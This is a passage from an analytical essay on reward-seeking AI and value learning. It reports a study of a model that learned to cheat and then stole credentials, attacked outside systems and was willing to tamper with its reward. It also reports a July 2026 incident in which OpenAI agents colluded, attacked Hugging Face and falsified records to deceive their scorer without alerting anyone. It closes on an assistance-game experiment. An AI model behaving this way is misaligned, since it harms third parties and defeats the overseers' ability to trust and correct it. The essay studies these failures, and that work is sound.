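In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) produced a strong reward-seeker by training a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 environments. All 80 came from real training runs, and the researchers knew the model could cheat in each of them. They consider it plausible that ordinary training could produce a similar model if developers put little effort into preventing such cheating.

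The model learned to cheat during training and then did much worse things in simulated tests. It stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. In one simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had decided against an attack for ethical reasons, and it attacked anyway. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

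Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack, so the training is a likely cause. But comparing the model before and after can't by itself separate the effect of cheating from the effect of so much extra reinforcement learning.

The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when no misbehavior would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current episode (the single task it was working on). They warn that its problem would have been very hard to detect with ordinary tests of behavior.

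In the interview, Cohen doubted that the argument would apply to agents too weak to take over the world, because people would switch them off as soon as they did anything that looked bad. That is a good reason for restraint if an agent cares about reward years from now. An agent that cares only about the current episode has no motive to seize lasting control, as Cohen expected, but it also loses nothing if its developers switch it off afterward, so it has one less reason to wait.

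### Agents that investigated their scorer

A large incident in July 2026 showed similar behavior outside a simulation. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines records of what followed. Two of the three researchers work for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and the third is at Redwood Research.

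OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many of the agents involved had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But after reading a paper about the test, they came to believe that a scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. This belief was enough to set hundreds of agents to work on deceiving the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers they had.

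Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour.

| Motive | Agents that expressed it | Agents for which it was the main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 | About 60 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 | About 30 |
| Helping other agents | 21 | Not listed as a main motive for a separate share |

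They didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and the first two motives often overlapped. But the broad result fits their other evidence, since most of the joint projects before the attack were also about ways to mislead the scorer.

At least 20% of the agents in the records showed interest in falsifying the account of their actions that they expected the scorer to read. About 7% managed it in small tests. Everitt and colleagues would call this input tampering. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people.

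Several of Cohen's assumptions describe these agents well. The agents formed hypotheses about how the scorer worked and ran experiments to test them. Agents near the end of their runs arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others after they had submitted their work.

However, those experiments are hard to explain if each agent was only maximizing its own score. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information that only others could use. Several had concluded that they had little chance of passing, so they had little to lose, but others gave up a large remaining budget under pressure from the group. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra said that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers. In their written reasoning, agents often spoke of helping their "peers" or "the collective", which no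 grader had asked them to do.

The agents also understood what people wanted. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, and a few refused to join or limited what they did. The rest went ahead. A handful considered alerting a person, but none did. This matches Soares's warning that a system can understand its designers' intentions without adopting them.

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced this behavior. Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that cheating during training contributed, because their model behaved similarly in a simulation based on the incident. Anthropic has reported on security incidents involving its own models, and says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It believes changes to its training environments have since improved its models' behavior, but expects cheating for reward to become harder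 to reduce as models advance.

### What this evidence can show about value learners

None of the models that tampered was a Bayesian value learner, because their developers did not give them candidate utility functions or a rule for using evidence to choose among them. Their behavior therefore can't confirm or refute the theorems about riggable and uninfluenceable learning, or show whether Everitt and Hutter's consistency constraint would prevent tampering in practice.

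The evidence does apply to the reward maximizer that Dewey wanted to replace. Dewey was wrong that reinforcement learners maximize reward by definition, but training can produce a system that comes close to doing so when it predicts that it is being graded. Real systems have also tampered in the kinds of ways that theorists had identified in diagrams and small grid environments. Designers of a value learner should therefore expect a capable system to find any advantageous way to steer its evidence that they leave open.

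The July incident also suggests that value learning would have to make an agent follow its developers' intentions as well as learn them. More information about OpenAI's intentions would not have helped much, because many of the agents already knew they were acting against those intentions. An agent whose evidence rule treated the intentions as decisive would have had no reason to deceive the scorer. But developers don't yet know how to ensure that a trained network follows such a rule, and training it by reward could teach it to pursue the score instead.

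### An assistance game at scale

The closest thing to a large-scale value learner is an assistant that Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues built in 2025 as part of work on assistance games. In the video game Minecraft, a person starts building a house, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, too many for the assistant to consider one by one.

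Their method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Its network predicts what the person will do next and how much reward each action will bring. The assistant uses both predictions to plan while it is still unsure of the goal. With this method, the sandwich drone would estimate the destination from what the customer does and plan a route that still works if the estimate is wrong.

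The assistant did better than others trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning. In a study with human participants, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. An approximation was good enough to be useful in a setting with an enormous number of goals, which answers one practical objection to value learning, that the calculations can't be done outside toy problems.

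The designers still had to supply a range of buildings for training and a model of how people build. The assistant's network also learned from reward, so Turner's and Cohen's question about what such a network ends up pursuing applies to it too. The assistant had little opportunity to reveal the answer in Minecraft, because it could place a block in the wrong spot but couldn't rewrite the score or talk the person into wanting a smaller house.
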